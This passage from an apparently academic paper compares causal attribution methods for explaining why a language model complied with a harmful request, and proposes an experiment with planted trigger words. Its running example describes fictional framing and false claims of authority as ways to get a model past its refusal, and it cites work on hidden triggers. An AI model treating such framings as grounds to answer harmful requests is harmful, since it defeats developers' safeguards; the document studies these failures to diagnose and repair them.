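Ideally, we would know what every component does and choose the mediators accordingly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic's team has shifted towards work with nearer-term uses. One of these is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including which "contextual factors" drove a model's decisions. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Understanding individual neurons would help us identify mediators, but we would still need to learn how they combine on a particular prompt.

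We can show that a feature was a cause without a complete account, because one witness is enough if it passes the checks for unnatural states and cancelling routes. Showing that a feature was not a cause is much harder, because we would have to rule out every possible witness. One of the models that Siu and colleagues studied has 39 relevant components even at the level of whole blocks, and these have about 550 billion subsets.

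The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires a model's output to stay the same when we remove any combination of its supposedly unimportant parts. Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so the method tries random ones and also uses an optimiser to look for the partial removals that change the output most. An investigator searching for witnesses has a similar problem and could use the same approach. If the optimiser finds no witness, that is stronger evidence against a feature being a cause than a failed random search, although a witness could still exist.

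## Testing which attributions are better

Searching for edits, searching for witnesses and computing Shapley values can give different attributions for the same prompt. We have to say what a good attribution should achieve before we can test which of them is best.

### Four aims and one prompt

One aim of attribution is to recover a known cause. In the earlier example, the prompt contained a harmful request (R), a developer's fictional framing (P) and a user's claim of authority (S), and the framing preempted the claim. If we know that the language model complied because it classified the request as fiction, and that it did not use the claim, a good attribution should include P and leave out S. The modified definition gives this result only if the causal model contains the right mediators.

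Another aim is to predict the effect of new edits, as Goethals and colleagues tried to do with new headlines. The irreducible edits, {R} and {P, S}, are better for this because they give the outcome for all eight combinations of features, as long as removing more features never restores the harm. The actual causes, R and P, don't show that the harm would continue without the framing, and Shapley values don't show which deletions would stop the harm.

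A developer may want a repair that still works when users reword the prompt. Masking the words "I am a doctor" won't help when the next user writes "I'm on the night shift at the hospital". The developer needs to know that fiction and claims of authority can both stop the model from refusing, and {P, S} shows this if we define the features by meaning rather than wording. To test a repair, we would measure how often the model gives harmful outputs on rewordings we didn't use in the search.

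Finally, we may want attributions to match human judgments of responsibility. If the user lied about being a doctor, many people might blame the user most, even though the lie had no effect. None of the methods would give that answer from the equations alone.

These aims also conflict in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that methods with good scores on automatic tests often fail to find the words that people mark as evidence. The methods aren't necessarily wrong, since a model may rely on words that people would ignore.

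### Why a smaller set is not a truer one

Kelly and Chockler compared ReX, which is based on actual causation, with two popular tools for explaining image classifiers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image, and Grad-CAM uses the classifier's hidden layers. Kelly and Chockler used each tool to rank the pixels, then revealed them in that order until the classifier gave its original label. Across three classifiers, this took about 4% of the image on average with ReX's ranking and about 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it took about 5% for one classifier and about 60% for another.

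This shows that ReX puts fewer unnecessary pixels near the top of its ranking, but not that the classifier relied on the top-ranked pixels when it saw the whole image. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels produced the right label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. ReX's advantage also nearly disappears when the revealed pixels must match the original confidence and masking them must change the label. Under this stricter standard, ReX needed about 53% of the image, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%.

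The size of the set depends on the classifier as well as the tool. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) applied ReX to 15 classifiers and found average sufficient set sizes between 5% and 25% of the image. For a picture of a seashell, one classifier needed very few pixels, all from a different region than the others used. The same image can also contain several sufficient sets, so finding a small one does not rule out others.

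The smaller of two sufficient sets of prompt features can be the wrong attribution. Suppose a prompt contains a request (R), a 200-word fictional framing (P) and a six-word claim of authority (S). {R, P} and {R, S} are each sufficient for a harmful answer, and {R, S} is much shorter. If the framing preempted the claim, {R, S} includes the claim, which had no effect, and omits the framing, which led the model to answer the request.

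The image comparison also can't show whether the modified definition improves on a complete edit search. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) notes that ReX and similar applications in effect use flat models, in which actual causes and irreducible edits are the same.

### What people count as a cause

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) gave about 2,000 people a story about a man who draws a ball from each of two boxes. Half learned that he needed both a green ball and a blue ball to win a dollar, and the other half learned that either one was enough. He always drew both and won. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win.

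People tended to call the green ball a cause when either ball was enough, even though it was not a but-for cause. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating was 0.64 even when he was certain to draw a blue ball. When he needed both, about 70% of the average ratings were between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Degrees of responsibility would rank the two cases the other way, giving the green ball 1/2 when either was enough and 1 when he needed both.

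Ratings also depended on how likely each draw was. A rarer green ball got more credit when both balls were needed and less when either was enough. The structural equations alone can't explain this. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking by normality allows probabilities to matter, but Morris and colleagues tested a version of it and found that it fitted the ratings less well than a rival theory, in which people imagine likely alternatives more often than unlikely ones.

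In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) asked 311 people to rate sets of causes. A player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins if the balls from both A and B, or from both C and D, are coloured. In one round, all four balls were coloured. Preventing the win would have required changing one ball from each winning pair, so the actual causes under the modified definition are A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. Participants gave the winning pairs, A with B and C with D, an average rating of 7.02 out of 9, compared with 4.90 for the pairs that the modified definition picks out.

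People seem to want a set that was enough to produce the outcome, whereas irreducible edits and actual causes are sets that we would have to change to prevent it. An investigator can report both kinds of set. Kelly and Chockler prove that if adding features never undoes the outcome, every sufficient set shares at least one member with every irreducible edit. In the running example, taking one feature from each of the irreducible edits {R} and {P, S} therefore gives the sufficient sets {R, P} and {R, S}.

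In another round, only the ball from C was white. The ball from D did nothing, because it needed a coloured ball from C. More than half of the participants gave it the lowest possible rating. This favours the updated and modified definitions over the original one, which counts D as a cause for the same reason it counts loading the unfired gun in the Hopkins-Pearl case. But all except 51 participants gave the highest possible rating to A and B as a pair. Under the modified definition, A and B are each causes, and AC3 rules out the pair.

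Participants also judged losses differently from wins. When all four balls are white, the modified definition gives the pairs (A, B) and (C, D) as the causes of the loss. Participants rated these pairs at 6.37 and the other pairs at 6.19, which was not a significant difference. The ratings are limited evidence about causal judgments, because participants were judging how well an event explained the result and may have given a low score to an event they considered a cause.

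*AC-REASON* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for language models to answer causal questions about stories involving people. It combines the Halpern-Pearl definition with the order of events, whether someone broke a norm and whether they acted intentionally. With this method, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions in one benchmark correctly. The average person agreed with the benchmark's answers only 69.6% of the time, so even a perfect attribution method would often disagree with individual people.

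Human judgments may be an even less reliable standard for long prompts. In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026) showed people videos of colliding billiard balls. As the scenes became more complex, people's judgments moved further from the predictions of a counterfactual model, and their explanations relied less on what would have happened otherwise. Agreement with human judgments can help us choose how to report responsibility, but it can't show which route was active inside a language model.

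### Tests with planted causes

Researchers can test whether a method recovers the true cause by planting one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a procedure that Bastings and colleagues proposed for text classifiers. They insert a known word into the training data as a shortcut, check that the trained classifier uses it, and see whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. But a single planted word can't test how a method handles redundant causes.

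Checking that the model uses the planted cause requires interventions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with a hidden trigger that makes them answer in French. In a late layer of one model, three internal features were among the top 20 by attribution score on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. *LLM Forensics* warns that such features can score highly because they take part in producing French, even when changing them doesn't control the behaviour.

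The closest existing test of actual causation comes from Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, but it attributes failures to messages between AI agents and not to parts of a prompt. They generated 480 cases in each of three rounds, in which several language-model agents worked together on mathematics problems. They then scored each method by the total difference between its responsibility scores and the correct ones. Their own system uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition along with rules about each agent's duties:

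| Method | Error on live failures | Error on planted redundancy | Error on planted preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, seeing the whole record | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Deleting one message at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.095 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Audita with duties | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last two columns come from CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents. In the accidents with redundant causes, two commands each have a responsibility of 1/2. Deleting them one at a time gives both a score of 0, which explains the error of 1.

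The results are only weak evidence about whether actual causation itself is better. Without the duty rules, Audita only tied with single deletions on the live failures and did worse than Shapley values. We would expect this tie if most causes of the live failures were but-for causes, because single deletions find all but-for causes. Audita did much better with the duty rules, but Du and Chen also used duties to define the correct scores.

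The preemption test is also easier than it sounds. Single deletions made no errors on it, so removing the effective command must have been enough to prevent the accident. There was no backup like Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. CulpaBench includes a useful pair of cases with identical messages, where the second command took effect in only one. Methods given only the messages returned the same verdict for both cases, so they got one of them wrong.

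In 2024, Mueller called for toy networks with overdetermination and preemption built in. The ten archetype checks in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* use such structures, but in an artificial causal model rather than a trained network. No published test appears to build these structures into a language model and compare edit searches, the modified definition and Shapley values on that model's prompts.

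### An experiment with two triggers

Such a test would not need harmful outputs. We could train small language models to end an answer with the word "lantern" (Z = 1) depending on two unrelated trigger words, T₁ and T₂. Two groups of activations, M₁ and M₂, would serve as mediators. We would train several models for each of four wirings and then ask each method why "lantern" appeared when both triggers were in the prompt. The equations predict these answers:

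| Wiring | Equations | Smallest edit | All irreducible edits | Modified definition | Shapley values of T₁, T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Z = T₁ ∧ T₂ | {T₁} or {T₂} | {T₁} and {T₂} | T₁ and T₂, each individually | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either suffices | M₁ = T₁, M₂ = T₂, Z = M₁ ∨ M₂ | {T₁, T₂} | {T₁, T₂} | T₁ and T₂ together | 1/2, 1/2 |
| T₁ forestalls T₂ | M₁ = T₁, M₂ = T₂ ∧ ¬M₁, Z = M₁ ∨ M₂ | {T₁, T₂} | {T₁, T₂} | T₁ alone | 1/2, 1/2 |
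| T₁ is a switch | M₁ = T₂ ∧ T₁, M₂ = T₂ ∧ ¬T₁, Z = M₁ ∨ M₂ | {T₂} | {T₂} | T₁ and T₂, each individually | 0, 1 |

Shapley values distinguish only the switch from the other three wirings. Irreducible edits also distinguish "both needed" from "either suffices", but not "either suffices" from "forestalls". The modified definition distinguishes "either suffices" from "forestalls", but gives the same causes for the switch as for "both needed". If we accept its causes only when they also belong to an irreducible edit, T₁ no longer counts as a cause in the switch case, and all four wirings get different attributions.

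We can check these predictions with the algorithm in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), which lists every actual cause under the modified definition and has been tested on causal models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables. It works backwards from the outcome not happening to the combinations of values that would allow this, so it doesn't have to try each alternative value in turn. The list also includes mediators, such as M₁ = 1, so we would keep only the causes made up of triggers.

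The smallest edit does too well in this table because nothing in the prompt represents the harmful request. We could add a third word that every wiring requires. The smallest edit would then always include just one word. In the second and third wirings, that would be the added word, so the edit would miss both triggers.

### Checking the wiring

Because "either suffices" and "forestalls" give the same answer to every prompt, we would have to train the mediators too. One way is to copy M₁ or M₂ from one run into another during training and teach the model to give the answer that the equations predict. Before testing any attribution method, we would then check each model on new prompts:

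1. Run all four combinations of triggers. "Lantern" should appear only where the equations predict it, and neutral words in place of the triggers should have no effect.
2. With both triggers present, read M₂. It should be on if either suffices and off if T₁ forestalls T₂.
3. Remove T₁ and hold M₂ at its value from the original run. "Lantern" should remain if either suffices and disappear if T₁ forestalls T₂.
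4. In the wirings with mediators, turn both off while the triggers are present. If "lantern" still appears, the model has learned another route.

We would exclude any model that failed, without looking at how the attribution methods performed on it.

The test would be circular if we applied the modified definition already knowing where M₁ and M₂ are. The definition would have to give the right answer on every model that passed the third check, because that check is itself a search for a witness. We should instead test whether an investigator who doesn't know where the mediators are can find them and reach the same verdict. Someone else should train the models and keep the wirings secret from the investigator.

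### Results for and against each method

The main evidence for the modified definition would be that investigators could tell "forestalls" from "either suffices" without help. Each trained model should count as one trial, since all its prompts share the same wiring. With ten models of each kind, an investigator who guessed would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. It would count against the method if investigators did no better than guessing, or if they found witnesses for neutral words as often as for triggers. It would count against the combined rule if the extra check against irreducible edits failed to remove the switch, or removed a trigger that had forestalled another.

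Irreducible edits can't recover the active route, so we should judge them by prediction and repair. The list of these edits should correctly predict the output for every combination of triggers, including in new prompts and, if we train the triggers as meanings instead of exact words, new paraphrases. If a search often missed {T₁, T₂} because of random variation or a time limit, that would be a failure of the search, not the definition. The smallest edit would do well if it led to equally good repairs with fewer runs, and badly if the output returned when a user reworded the request.

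Shapley values would gain support if people who knew the causal structure divided responsibility in the same proportions. We could ask them to rate single triggers and pairs, as Konuk and colleagues did, and use neutral stories so that norms don't affect the ratings. If people gave T₁ most of the responsibility when it preempted T₂, equal Shapley values would match their judgments poorly, even if the values accurately described the average effect of adding each word.

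Even if the modified definition clearly succeeds, the result might not hold for ordinary refusals. The planted mediators would be compact and either on or off, while the signals behind a real refusal may be spread across many neurons and partly cancel. A second round could train models in which each mediator is spread over several layers or offset by an opposing signal, and measure how quickly the investigators' accuracy falls.
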